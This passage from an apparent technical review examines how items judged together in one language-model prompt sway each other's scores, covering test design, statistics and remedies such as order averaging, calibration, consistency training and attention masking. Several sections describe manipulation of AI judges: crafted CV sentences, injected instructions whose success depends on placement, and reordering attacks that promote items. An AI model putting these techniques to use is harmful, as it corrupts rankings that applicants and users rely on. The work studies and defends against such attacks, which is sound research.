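If a crafted item always comes first, its effect can't be separated from the effect of being first. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this in their tests of sales claims. For every pair of products and every price, they ran 24 trials, six for each combination of which product carried the claim and whether that product came first or second. They also tested claims against neutral sentences of similar length, and neutral sentences against each other.

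This kind of balance removes position bias from the average but can also hide it. A model that always picks the first product will pick the one with the claim exactly half the time, the same rate as a model that has no position bias and is unaffected by the claim. Buecheler and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B from comparisons between models because its choices depended mainly on position. Studies should therefore report results for each position alongside the average.

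Verdicts from the same prompt are also not independent. Suppose a crafted item shares each prompt with 24 others, and the changes in their scores correlate at 0.1. The standard formula for clustered data divides the number of observations by 1 + 23 × 0.1, or 3.3, to get the effective number. A hundred prompts therefore yield 2,400 verdicts, but these give only as much information about the average change as about 730 independent verdicts would. The usual remedy is to compute confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, or whole sets of items if the same set appears in several prompts.

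Allowing for clustering made a modest difference in Xie and Alanwar's main experiment. It multiplied the standard deviation of the membership effect by 0.90 to 1.19 and reduced the number of clear effects from six to five. Clustering could matter more with a crafted item, which may push all its neighbours in the same direction, than with random neighbours, which help some items and hurt others. Resampling also needs enough clusters. Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials per claim but used only six pairs of products, and they warn that their intervals may be too narrow.

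An experiment with several neighbours, models and measures has many chances to produce an apparent effect by accident, so there is reason to set the rules before seeing the data. Rajput and colleagues fixed five hypotheses, the test items, the analysis code and the criteria for *no* effect in advance. For extra questions in a request, the 90 percent interval for the change in probability had to lie within ±0.02. This is stricter than failing to find a significant difference, which may only mean that the sample was too small.

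They also reran 15,000 calls at the end to check whether the hosted model had changed during the experiment, which had paused for about six hours when their account ran out of credit. The rerun showed no drift.

Xie and Alanwar first required that their editing procedure reproduce 99.5 percent of the model's verdicts when they edited nothing. A small trial run showed that numerical differences could change the verdict in near-ties, so they exempted near-ties before the main experiment and reported the change. In the full run, the procedure failed to reproduce 50 verdicts on comments and answers. Ten of those weren't near-ties, so even the relaxed rule held only approximately.

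### Three mistakes and how much they matter

A balanced design can still give some positions too much weight. Xie and Alanwar's choice of five slots, for example, gave too much weight to the first. A plain average over the five slots gave a flip rate of 9.6 percent for neighbour order. Weighting the slots to match how they occur in a batch of 25 raised the rate to 10.8 percent.

This figure can be checked against the one item in 25 that keeps its slot by chance when a batch is reshuffled. Among those items, 11.0 percent of decisions changed, close to the weighted result. Correcting the gap of only about one point changed the planned test for membership from a clear pass to a borderline result.

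Experiments that measure only accuracy can miss interference altogether. Frohmann and colleagues found that measures of ranking quality in search can miss it too. The flip rate, or how often the model's answer changes, is a better measure but still coarse, because it doesn't register a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues detected effects much more easily when they compared the full probabilities for each question.

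Altering many items at once can overstate or understate the effect of altering just one. Yin and colleagues added an instruction to every irrelevant passage for a query, which can exaggerate the danger of a single altered passage. In Baxi and colleagues' tests, the advantage to each altered résumé shrank as more candidates used the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally qualified candidates, the advantage was close to zero once about 80 percent of them used it. Testing the sentence only by altering most of the résumés would have suggested that it hardly works, although it works very well for a single applicant.

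### A test for one crafted item

The following protocol applies these methods to the question of whether one crafted CV changes how a model judges the others.

1. Draw 50 sets of five CVs. Put each set in five orders, so that the CV to be altered appears once in every slot.
2. Prepare three versions of this CV: the original, one with a crafted sentence and one with a harmless sentence. The two sentences should have the same number of tokens and stand in the same place.
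3. Run every prompt twice with each version, keeping the other CVs and their slots the same, and mix the calls in random order. This takes 50 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,500 calls.
4. Drop the altered CV from the output. In a ranking, delete it and close the gap. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, use the log-odds between the remaining candidates.
5. Compare the crafted version with the harmless one. Measure the change in each remaining score and count the pairs of candidates that swap order.
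6. Remove the noise with the squared-excess estimator, and compute intervals by resampling whole sets.

Before the main run, the experimenter should also decide how large a change would count as contamination and how small a change would count as none.

The harmless sentence might be "Eli sent this CV as a PDF file." It lengthens the CV and shifts the later CVs by the same number of tokens as the crafted sentence, but it gives no reason to change anyone's score. Comparing the scores with and without this sentence shows the effect of the extra length alone.

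The next table gives invented results for one set, averaged over the orders and repeats.

| Version of Eli's CV | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless sentence | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Crafted sentence | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

With the crafted sentence, Ana drops from first place to third. She loses one place because Eli rises to the top, which is self-promotion. She loses the other because Ben overtakes her, and he still ranks above her after we drop Eli from the list. Compared with the harmless version, Ana's score falls by 0.11, Chloe's by 0.04 and Dev's by 0.06, while Ben's rises by 0.01. The average change across these four is −0.05.

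Dev's result shows why the harmless version is necessary. If the pass mark is 0.50, he passes alongside Eli's original CV but fails alongside both the harmless and the crafted versions. The crafted sentence lowers his score further, but any longer CV from Eli might have been enough to fail him. Comparing only the original and crafted versions could lead a reader to attribute his failure to what the crafted sentence says.

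Suppose that, over all 50 sets, 14 percent of the remaining pairs are ordered differently in the crafted and harmless versions. Two runs of the same crafted prompt disagree on 7 percent of pairs, and two runs of the same harmless prompt disagree on 5 percent. The squared excess is 14 − (7 + 5)/2 = 8 percent, or 0.08, and its square root is 0.28. The crafted sentence therefore typically changes the probability that one candidate ranks above another by about 28 percentage points. The interval around this estimate shows whether 50 sets are enough to rule out chance.

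The squared excess doesn't show whether the crafted sentence raises or lowers Ana's score, so the signed changes have to be averaged separately. If the sentence lowers her score in half of the orders and raises it in the other half, the average change may be zero even though the squared excess is large. Comparing the changes across the slots for Eli's CV would show whether their direction depends on its position.

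The position of the crafted text in the batch can make a large difference. In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, a malicious question worked best when it came first, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the success rate differed by up to 27 percent between the beginning and the middle of the batch. Placement within the item can matter too. When Yin and colleagues moved an injected instruction from the end of a passage to the start, its success rate on Qwen3-32B in pairwise comparisons fell from 95 to 58 percent. Qian and colleagues measured a similar rate of 59 percent for this model with the instruction at the start, but concluded that placement hardly matters. A full test would therefore try the instruction at both the start and the end of the passage.

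With an open model, the experimenter can also test how the influence reaches Ana's score. The experimenter keeps the crafted text but, before the model judges Ana, replaces its verdict on Eli with the one from the harmless version. If Ana's score recovers, the influence probably came through Eli's verdict. This result needs some caution, because a verdict that doesn't fit the text can itself affect the model's later judgments.

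The parts of this protocol have been published, but no study seems to have run all of it on rankings or grades. *Efficient but Vulnerable* comes closest. It adds a malicious instruction to one question in a batch and compares the answers with those from a clean batch. But its accuracy figures include the malicious question, and its main comparison has no control with a harmless instruction of equal length.

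A researcher who tries 100 crafted sentences and reports the strongest will overstate its effect, because part of its lead is probably due to luck. Choosing the sentence using one group of CV sets and measuring its effect on another avoids this bias.

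## What reduces the influence while keeping the items in one prompt?

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore the order of the items. Zhang and colleagues tested five such instructions on their film ranker by repeating the attack in which a client tries 50 orders and keeps the best one. The attack lifted 12 percent of the target films into the top five with the original prompt, and 12 to 13 percent with the added instructions.

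This test made it hard for an instruction to work. The ranker had been trained with the original wording, and it writes no text, so it couldn't follow the version that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A chat model might respond better. But the grading prompt that Xie and Alanwar used also stated that each answer was graded on its own, and grading the answers in a batch still changed many verdicts.

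Other remedies combine several runs, correct the model's output or retrain the model.

### Averaging over several orders

*Permutation self-consistency*, a method from 2023, has the model rank the same candidates several times, shuffling the input list each time. The final ranking is the one that differs from these rankings on the fewest pairs of candidates in total. If three runs return ABC, ACB and BAC, the final ranking is ABC, which differs from each of the other two on one pair.

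If the model returns scores, one can instead average each candidate's scores across several orders, a method called *batched self-consistency*. Frohmann and colleagues did this with ten orders per query on untrained Qwen3-4B. The overlap between the sets of documents that a threshold keeps rose from 0.44 to 0.71, and the share of answers that change fell from 22 to 16 percent. These figures compare one average of ten orders with another. Averaging ten orders takes ten times as much computation for every query.

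Averaging also raised nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.465. But a single random order already reached 0.415, so nearly half of the gain probably comes from shuffling the search engine's order.

More repeatable decisions aren't always more accurate. On four datasets of model responses with clear right answers, averaging raised the share of correct top choices from 68.0 to 73.7 percent. Most of the gain came from two of them. On a third, RM-Bench, accuracy rose only from 70.9 to 71.1 percent.

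### Why voting over one batch leaves many flips

The equivalent in batch grading is to grade the same batch in several orders and take a majority vote on each item. Xie and Alanwar did this with their five smaller models on comments and student answers. They randomly split the items into batches twice, graded every batch in nine orders, and counted how many majority verdicts differed between the two splits.

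| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Reordering a batch gives an item new slots and a new neighbour order, but the neighbours stay the same. In the notation used earlier for order (O), slot (S), membership (M) and interaction (I), the share of positive votes over m random orders has variance

M + (O + S + I) / m

Using more orders shrinks the second term but leaves M, the variance from membership, unchanged. For Qwen3-4B on student answers, the total variance with one order is about 0.068, of which membership contributes 0.008. Nine orders reduce the rest from 0.060 to 0.007, which raises membership's share of the total from 11 percent to about half.

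Membership isn't the main reason so many flips remain, though. The number of flips falls much more slowly than the variance, and a majority vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, nine orders would leave 42 to 45 percent of the flips even if membership had no effect. Averaging the language model's probabilities instead of counting votes helped only a little, leaving 49 to 60 percent of the flips. Xie and Alanwar estimate that with unlimited orders, 4.5 to 8.9 percent of items would still get different verdicts in the two splits.

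Voting across several orders of a batch can also take more input tokens than giving each answer its own prompt when the answers are long. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 50-token answers, running a 25-answer batch in nine orders takes 810 input tokens per answer, compared with 1,050 for separate prompts. With 1,000-token answers, it takes 9,360 per answer, compared with 2,000.

### Sampling different batches

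Averaging over batch membership as well requires changing each item's neighbours between runs. Xie and Alanwar graded every item in 15 random batches and compared the majority verdict with the one the item gets alone. The two differed for 12.6 percent of items, while the verdict from a single batch differed from the solo verdict for 16.0 percent.

Voting over batches can't remove a shift that occurs in most of them. Suppose an answer passes when the model judges it alone but fails in 80 percent of batches. A single batch then matches the separate verdict 20 percent of the time, but the majority vote of 15 batches almost never does. Some of the disagreement between batched and separate verdicts occurs because the model is stricter or more lenient overall when it judges in batches. Adjusting the threshold so that batches passed as many items as separate prompts reduced the disagreement from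 12.6 to 10.4 percent.

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to search. They define a document's *contextual relevance* as the probability that the model judges it relevant, averaged over all the batches it could appear in. Their algorithm, TS-SetRank, estimates this from 100 calls with ten documents each:

1. Give each of the 100 documents two counts, α and β, both starting at 1.
2. For the first calls, draw ten documents at random and ask the model which are relevant. Add 1 to α for each document it selects and 1 to β for each of the others.
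3. For the remaining calls, draw a random number for each document from a Beta(α, β) distribution and put the ten documents with the highest numbers into the next batch. Update the counts in the same way.
4. Rank the documents by α / (α + β).

A document that the model selected in six of eight batches has α = 7 and β = 3, so its score is 0.7. Step 3, called *Thompson sampling*, favours documents that look relevant, but a document with few judgements has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high number too.

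The table gives nDCG@10 on BRIGHT, the benchmark of searches that require reasoning, and on BEIR, a broader collection of search tasks.

| Method | Calls per query | BRIGHT | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0 | 0.235 | 0.357 |
| Setwise sorting, three documents at a time | about 110 | 0.256 | 0.408 |
| Random batches only | 100 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| TS-SetRank, 75 random and 25 adaptive calls | 100 | 0.294 | 0.429 |

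Plain random batches provide most of the gain over sorting. The adaptive step matters more with fewer calls. After 50 calls on BEIR, the more adaptive versions scored 0.417, compared with 0.393 for random batches.

Averaging doesn't correct a model that misjudges documents in most batches. On BRIGHT's earth science questions, random batches scored 0.459, while the original keyword search scored 0.522. Adaptive sampling can do worse than random batches by concentrating on the wrong documents. On LeetCode programming problems, random batches scored 0.164 and the fully adaptive version scored 0.119.

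The adaptive step also changes what the algorithm estimates, because the model increasingly judges high-scoring documents alongside one another instead of alongside random documents. Huang and colleagues measured ranking quality but did not measure how often two runs of TS-SetRank lead to the same decision.

### Subtracting the position bias

Averaging needs many runs to cancel out position bias. *Calibration* instead tries to measure the bias and subtract it. *Learning from Emptiness* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CapCal, a calibration method for models that write a ranking as a list of passage numbers.

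CapCal runs the model on a second prompt with the same query and passage numbers, but with every passage replaced by "This is a placeholder". A model without position bias would then give each number the same probability. Any deviation from this counts as bias, and the corrected score of passage d is

S(d) = P(d | real prompt) − α · [P(d | placeholder prompt) − 1/n]

where n is the number of passages the model has yet to rank. The weight α is proportional to the entropy of the model's probabilities, so the correction is strong when the model is unsure and weak when it is confident.

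The next table shows an invented example with four passages and α = 0.5.

| Passage | Real prompt | Placeholder prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.175 |

Passage 1 would have come first, but part of its lead came from its position in the prompt, so passage 3 moves ahead of it. The method takes only one extra pass through the model, but it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

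Lv and colleagues report that CapCal produced large gains for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose average nDCG@10 rose from 0.499 to 0.549 on five web-search collections and from 0.297 to 0.356 on five specialised ones. CapCal beat permutation self-consistency with ten orders on nine of the ten collections. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gains were only 0.002 on the web-search collections and 0.021 on the specialised ones, and quality fell on two collections.

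The estimated bias also depends on the placeholder more than Lv and colleagues' conclusions suggest. They tried eight kinds, including blank spaces and random text. On one of the five web-search collections, six of the eight produced worse rankings than using no calibration.

All these results concern ranking quality. When Frohmann and colleagues applied CapCal to untrained Qwen3-4B, they found no measurable gain in quality or in the stability of decisions. nDCG@10 went from 0.370 to 0.372, and the overlap of retained sets went from 0.44 to 0.43. This doesn't contradict the gains that Lv and colleagues found, because Frohmann and colleagues used a larger model than Qwen3-0.6B and read a grade for each passage instead of having the model write a ranking. But those gains may not carry over to a scorer of this kind.

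CapCal may have failed because it can measure only a general preference for certain slots. Its prompt is full of placeholders, so it contains none of the neighbours' texts. When Frohmann and colleagues broke down the variation in each document's score across orders, the document's slot and which of the five prompts it was in explained less than a fifth. The rest is consistent with influence from the neighbours, though it may include other interactions.

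### Training the model to give the same scores in every order

Retraining moves the cost from every query to a single training run. The *order-consistency training* proposed by Frohmann and colleagues shows the model the same documents in N different orders and minimises

L = meanₐ (s₁(d) − y(d))² + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ meanₐ (sᵢ(d) − s̄(d))²

Here meanₐ is the average over all documents d in the prompt, sᵢ(d) is the score of document d in order i, s̄(d) is its average score over the N orders, and y(d) is a target score from a teacher model. The first term keeps the scores accurate, and the second penalises their variance across orders. Without the first term, the model could minimise the second by giving every document the same score.

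Frohmann and colleagues use two orders and set λ to 5 for search. Suppose a document has a target grade of 2.1 and the model gives it 2.4 in one order and 1.8 in the other. The first term is 0.3² = 0.09. Both scores are 0.3 from their average, so the variance is also 0.09, and multiplying by λ gives 0.45. In this example, the penalty for the difference between the two scores is therefore five times the penalty for the error in the first one.

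The teacher can be the untrained model itself, so the method doesn't need a stronger model or human labels. The table compares the method with other ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same teacher's scores. Instability is the index τ-PSI, which is 0 when every order of the candidates in the prompt gives the same ranking.

| Method | nDCG@10 | Instability | Overlap of retained sets | Answers that change | Training pairs that change |
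|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.44 | 22% | 88% |
| No training, ten orders averaged | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.71 | 16% | 64% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.66 | 18% | 87% |
| Teacher's scores averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.74 | 15% | 72% |
| DebiasFirst, adapted to scores | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.76 | 16% | 72% |
| Shuffled training | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.76 | 16% | 71% |
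| Order-consistency training | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.84 | 13% | 66% |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, order-consistency training cut instability from 0.209 to 0.083 without lowering ranking quality. Shuffled training, which also shows the model several orders but doesn't penalise differences between them, achieved nearly two thirds of this reduction, and the penalty accounts for the rest. On all 12 base models that Frohmann and colleagues trained, order-consistency training also gave lower instability than averaging the teacher's scores.

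A single run of the trained model gives more stable retained sets and answers than ten averaged runs of the untrained model, but slightly less stable training pairs. Training also adds to the benefit of averaging. With ten orders averaged, the overlap of retained sets reached 0.95 after order-consistency training, compared with 0.87 after plain fine-tuning.

Scoring two orders roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and the main model took about 90 GPU-hours to train. But with only 1,000 training queries, the model was more stable on nearly every collection than one trained on 30,000 queries with averaged teacher scores.

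After training, order still has a considerable effect on some decisions. On the datasets with clear right answers, reordering the responses changed whether the top response was correct for 45 percent of prompts, down from 65 percent without training.

### Balancing the training data

DebiasFirst (Qiao and colleagues) aims to reduce position bias by reweighting the training loss. It first estimates how often a reranker moves a passage from input slot i to output rank r, using 3,000 queries with 20 passages each, shuffled ten times. During training, it divides the loss for each pair of passages by the estimated frequencies of their moves. If passages reach first place from slot 1 ten times as often as from slot 20, a move from slot 20 to first place gets ten times the weight of one from slot 1.

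The method also balances the training lists by rotating them. Four passages might appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each passage appears in every position once. But B immediately follows A in three of the four lists, so rotation varies each passage's position much more than it varies which passage comes before it.

On the ten datasets where shuffling hurt First, DebiasFirst's nDCG@10 only fell from 0.524 to 0.520. Most of the protection came from varying the order of the training lists:

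| Training lists | Search engine's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in order | 0.502 | 0.403 |
| Random shuffling | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| Rotation | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Rotation and weighted loss (DebiasFirst) | 0.524 | 0.520 |

The trade-off is that DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr, First and ListT5 when the relevant passage was in one of the first three slots. A system whose search engine usually puts the best passage first may lose some quality on those queries.

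Averaging over orders adds less once training has reduced the bias. DebiasFirst with a single order beat First with permutation self-consistency in all 20 orders tested on one collection and in 17 of 20 on another. Adding permutation self-consistency to DebiasFirst still improved its ranking a little.

### Defending against promotion by reordering

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar penalty as a defence against clients who choose the order of the list. For each training list, they score the candidates in two orders and use the softmax function to turn each set of scores into probabilities, p and q. To the ordinary ranking loss they add the Kullback–Leibler divergence

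KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · ln(p(c) / q(c)), summed over all candidates c

which is 0 when both orders give the same probabilities. If three films have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one order and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the other, the penalty is 0.10. Zhang and colleagues call this *permutation-consistency regularisation*.

The table shows the ranking quality and the share of target items that a client could move into the top five by trying 50 orderings.

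| Domain | Promoted, ordinary training | Promoted, with penalty | nDCG@10, ordinary training | nDCG@10, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.120 | 0.007 | 0.829 | 0.777 |
| Books | 0.480 | 0.067 | 0.618 | 0.552 |
| Fashion | 0.297 | 0.047 | 0.449 | 0.424 |

On films, successful promotions fell from 36 to 2 out of 300. Training on shuffled lists without the penalty barely helped, at 0.117. Unlike order-consistency training in search, the penalty clearly lowered ranking quality, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

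Plain shuffling failed for Zhang and colleagues, although it helped a great deal in search, possibly because the training data differed. Search training lists tend to put relevant passages first, and shuffling removes that pattern. Zhang and colleagues had already inserted the relevant items at random positions, so shuffling had little left to correct.

### Do the remedies work when the neighbours change?

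Most of these methods target the order of a fixed set of items, although the instability figures for search also reflect changed neighbours. Frohmann and colleagues also tested changing the set itself. They removed one random document from the 100, added the search engine's next result at the end and kept the others in order. They compared the two rankings of the 99 shared documents on 15 collections.

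Instability was 0.099 after plain fine-tuning, 0.063 with averaged teacher scores and 0.031 after order-consistency training. Order-consistency training therefore reduced instability even under a change that wasn't included in the training. However, the trained model remained sensitive to a trivial change, the renaming of document labels.

The test can't separate the effect of which documents share a prompt from the effect of their positions, because it changes both for many documents. Removing document 30, for example, moves every later document up one place and puts documents 41, 61 and 81 into the previous prompt. Removing a document without adding another gave almost the same result, so the new document mattered little.

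| Remedy | Extra cost | What it targets | Evidence with changed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over orders of one batch | Three to nine times the calls | Order and slot | 52–60% of flips remain after nine orders |
| Random batches and TS-SetRank | 100 calls per query | Order, slot and membership | Better rankings; stability of decisions not measured |
| CapCal | One extra pass | Slot | No measurable gain in stability |
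| DebiasFirst | Retraining | Mainly slot | Lower instability when shuffling also changed the neighbours |
| Order-consistency training | Retraining with two orders | Order and slot | Instability of 0.031 instead of 0.099 after one document was replaced |
| Permutation-consistency regularisation | Retraining with two orders | Order and slot | None |

None of these experiments included an item crafted to manipulate the scores, and penalizing score differences between item orders does not directly train a model to resist one. If Eli's CV lowers Ana's score by 0.1 in every order, her scores still match and the penalty is zero.

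## Is it better to judge each item alone?

The remedies so far keep the items in one prompt and weaken their influence on one another. A developer can also remove the influence by giving each item its own prompt or by changing the model so that items in the same prompt can't attend to one another. Either method makes each verdict independent of the other items, so a crafted item can't change anyone else's score, although Eli can still raise his own.

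### One item per prompt

When Ben's answer is alone in the prompt, only noise and the wording of the prompt can change its grade. *Prompt caching* now removes much of the cost of repeating the instructions for every item, which is the usual objection to judging items alone. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and charges less for that part when a later prompt begins with the same text.

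Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost per item. S is the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L is the number in an item, k is the batch size, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The last column shows the cost when S = 1,000, L = 50, k = 25 and c = 0.1, expressed as the equivalent number of tokens at the normal price.

| Set-up | Cost per item | Example |
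|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 1,050 |
| One item per prompt, cached instructions | cS + L | 150 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 90 |
| Batch, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 54 |

Grading an item alone with cached instructions therefore costs (c − 1/k)S more than grading it in an uncached batch, which is (0.1 − 0.04) × 1,000 = 60 tokens here. This difference doesn't depend on the item's length, so with 1,000-token essays it would add less than 6 percent to the cost. Separate prompts are cheaper if c is below 1/k, so when cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, they cost less than uncached batches of fewer than ten items.

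Judging each item in a separate prompt also compares well with grading a batch in three orders and taking a vote. Voting uses 162 tokens per item, even with cached instructions, and most of the flips remain.

The formulas leave out the output tokens and the one-time cost of filling the cache. They also assume that all the shared text comes before the item, but Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the final request after the items. Anthropic, and OpenAI for models from GPT-5.6 on, charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, but they only cache prefixes above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. With some of these models, the 1,000-token instructions in the example would be too short to cache, so each item would again be billed as 1,050 tokens at the normal price. People who run a model on their own hardware can reuse a prefix of any length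 with almost no extra computation.

### One prompt, with the items hidden from one another

The second method is the ranker that Bito and colleagues call InvariRank, which combines blocked attention with shared position numbers. It works as follows:

1. The prompt starts with the shared context, which consists of the instruction and the user's history. The candidates follow, each between two markers.
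2. A mask limits attention. Tokens in the context can attend only to earlier context. Tokens in a candidate can attend to the context and to earlier tokens of the same candidate.
3. Every candidate's position numbers start right after the context. If the context has 300 tokens, a film description of 12 tokens gets positions 301 to 312 and one of 15 tokens gets 301 to 315, whichever comes first.
4. The score of a candidate is the average log-probability of its tokens, and the ranker sorts the candidates by score.

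The score now depends only on the shared context H and the candidate cᵢ, so sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ). Apart from rounding, this is the score the same model would give the candidate in a prompt of its own. The mask is therefore equivalent to pointwise scoring in a single pass, and the model processes the context only once.

The candidates still meet during training. For each pair in which candidate i is more relevant than candidate j, the loss is

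|ΔnDCGᵢⱼ| · ln(1 + e^(−σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where ΔnDCGᵢⱼ is the change in nDCG if the two swapped places and σ is a constant. The loss is large when the less relevant candidate scores higher, particularly near the top of the list. The model thus learns which films should outrank which, although it never sees two films together when it scores them.

The next table compares InvariRank with an ordinary ranker that Bito and colleagues trained with the same loss.

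| Model and products | nDCG@10, ordinary | nDCG@10, InvariRank | Agreement across orders (τ), ordinary | Agreement across orders (τ), InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

InvariRank's rankings hardly depend on the input order, but their quality is lower by 0.02 to 0.05. Agreement is slightly below 1, presumably because rounding can reorder films with nearly equal scores.

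When Zhang and colleagues used the same design to defend against reordering attacks, nDCG@10 fell from 0.829 to 0.784 on films, from 0.449 to 0.424 on fashion and from 0.618 to 0.510 on books. A ranker that scored each film separately reached 0.763. It had the same information about each film as the masked ranker, so the 0.02 gap between them probably comes from how they were trained.

These losses may overstate the value of comparison. In both studies, the lists mix products the user later rated with products from a retrieval model or the catalogue. A model that sees the whole list could learn to pick out products that don't resemble the rest, which would help less with real lists, but neither study tests whether this happens.

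Masking requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't available for most commercial models. In batch grading, even with the items and verdicts masked, an answer's grade might still change if its label depends on its slot, for example if it is c7 in one prompt and c12 in another.

### What is lost without comparison

Some judgements are relative, such as picking the best of ten answers. Doing this from separate scores assumes that the model applied the same standard in all ten calls. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers *reward models*, which score responses so that developers can train or select from them. It recommends separate scoring when each response needs its own score, and pairwise comparison when relative quality matters more. *RewardAnything* (2025) makes a similar case against separate scores, but points out that comparing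 every pair among ten responses takes 45 calls, while its own model ranks all ten in one call.

Scores given separately can also bunch together, as the larger models' scores for comments did in Xie and Alanwar's study. If eight of ten scholarship essays get 4 out of 5, a committee can't choose three winners from the grades alone. Grading the essays in one batch shows the model the range of quality its scores have to cover.

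You can separate tied items without putting them in one prompt by using the probabilities behind each grade. Suppose the model gives one essay a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely grade for both is 4, but their expected grades are 4.1 and 4.4. Frohmann and colleagues use expected grades for all the scorers they train.

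Scoring an item on a finer scale doesn't help when the information needed to judge it is in another item. In the sea otter example from Huang and colleagues, it is reasonable to reject the urchin passage if the prompt includes it alone or with a passage about whales.

Huang and colleagues expect strong dependencies of this kind in questions whose answer combines several documents and in searches for citations. They assume ordinary search benchmarks such as BEIR don't have them. If they are right, scoring passages together should help with multi-document questions and make little difference to ordinary search.

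### When joint scoring improves the result

Frohmann and colleagues' results fit this expectation. They used the Qwen3-4B scorer from their order-consistency training to score the same candidates together and one at a time. The table gives the change in quality from scoring them together instead of one at a time. The first two rows use nDCG@10, and the others use nDCG@1, which depends only on the top response.

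| Task | Candidates per prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Passage relevance, 18 collections | 20 | 0.000 |
| Questions over several documents, 3 collections | 10 | +0.043 |
| Responses, PPE-MATH | up to 4 | +0.096 |
| Responses, PPE MMLU-Pro | up to 4 | +0.074 |
| Responses, RewardBench-2 | up to 4 | +0.020 |
| Responses, Nectar | up to 4 | +0.006 |
| Responses, RM-Bench | up to 4 | −0.040 |

The gain on multi-document questions comes from the content of the other passages, not from the longer prompt. When the researchers swapped the nine other passages for unrelated ones of the same length, the score fell by 0.048. The extra length and the change in position raised the score by only 0.003, and the longer answer template lowered it by 0.008.

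Scoring passages together also led to better answers. Frohmann and colleagues gave another model the five highest-scoring passages for each of 200 questions per collection and measured F1, the word overlap between its answer and the correct one.

| Collection | Passages scored together | Passages scored alone | Scored alone after training on group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.734 |
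| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.546 | 0.532 | 0.524 |
| MuSiQue | 0.531 | 0.459 | 0.487 |

The last column shows a compromise in which a teacher model scores passages in groups and a student model learns to reproduce those scores from one passage at a time. This recovered most of the advantage on HotpotQA, some of it on MuSiQue and none on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The student can learn which passages tend to be useful, but it can't take into account what the other passages contain.

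The scorer's training used groups, which might explain why it did worse on single items. A model trained to score passages one at a time reached an nDCG@10 of 0.466 on passage relevance, compared with 0.459 for joint scoring, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On responses, the model trained for separate scoring also did worse than joint scoring on PPE-MATH (0.719 against 0.805) but better on RM-Bench (0.754 against 0.721). A small Gemma 4 model showed the same pattern on both benchmarks.

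It isn't clear why the response collections differ. With maths problems, seeing several responses reach the same answer may help the model spot a wrong one, but the experiment doesn't test this. The format may also matter less than the training data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size that scores each response alone, was trained on far more human preferences and did better than the joint scorer on three of the five collections.

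Joint scoring also saves time. Ranking a query's passages with 20 in each prompt took 45 percent less time than scoring them one by one.

### Choosing a label

Comparison has a clearer advantage in classification. Rajput and colleagues first had Jev choose a label for a text from a list. They then had it answer a separate yes/no question about each label, and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". Asking separate questions removes the effect of added labels, but it found the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 labels, its accuracy was 69.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for choosing from the list.

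Ties explain little of this. Counting every tie that included the right label as correct still gave only 78.5 percent overall, compared with 85.4 percent. A more likely reason is that several labels can fit the same message. "Card payment declined" and "card not working" may both deserve a "yes", and yes/no answers don't show which fits better.

The texts were still judged separately, so the result doesn't support batching customers' messages. A bank can show the model all its labels at once without showing it other customers' messages.

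### Reward models that score responses in groups

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. If grading the responses together lowers every score by 0.1, the differences between scores stay the same, and so does the training signal. Grading responses together therefore suits GRPO better than it suits a fixed pass mark.

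Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model that reads all the responses to a question about an image or video in one pass and scores each one. They compared it with versions that score one response at a time, using the same base models and training data. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the response that people preferred from 54.0 to 64.8 percent, averaged over six benchmarks. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the share rose only from 63.0 to 65.1 percent, and separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks, all of which compare just two responses.

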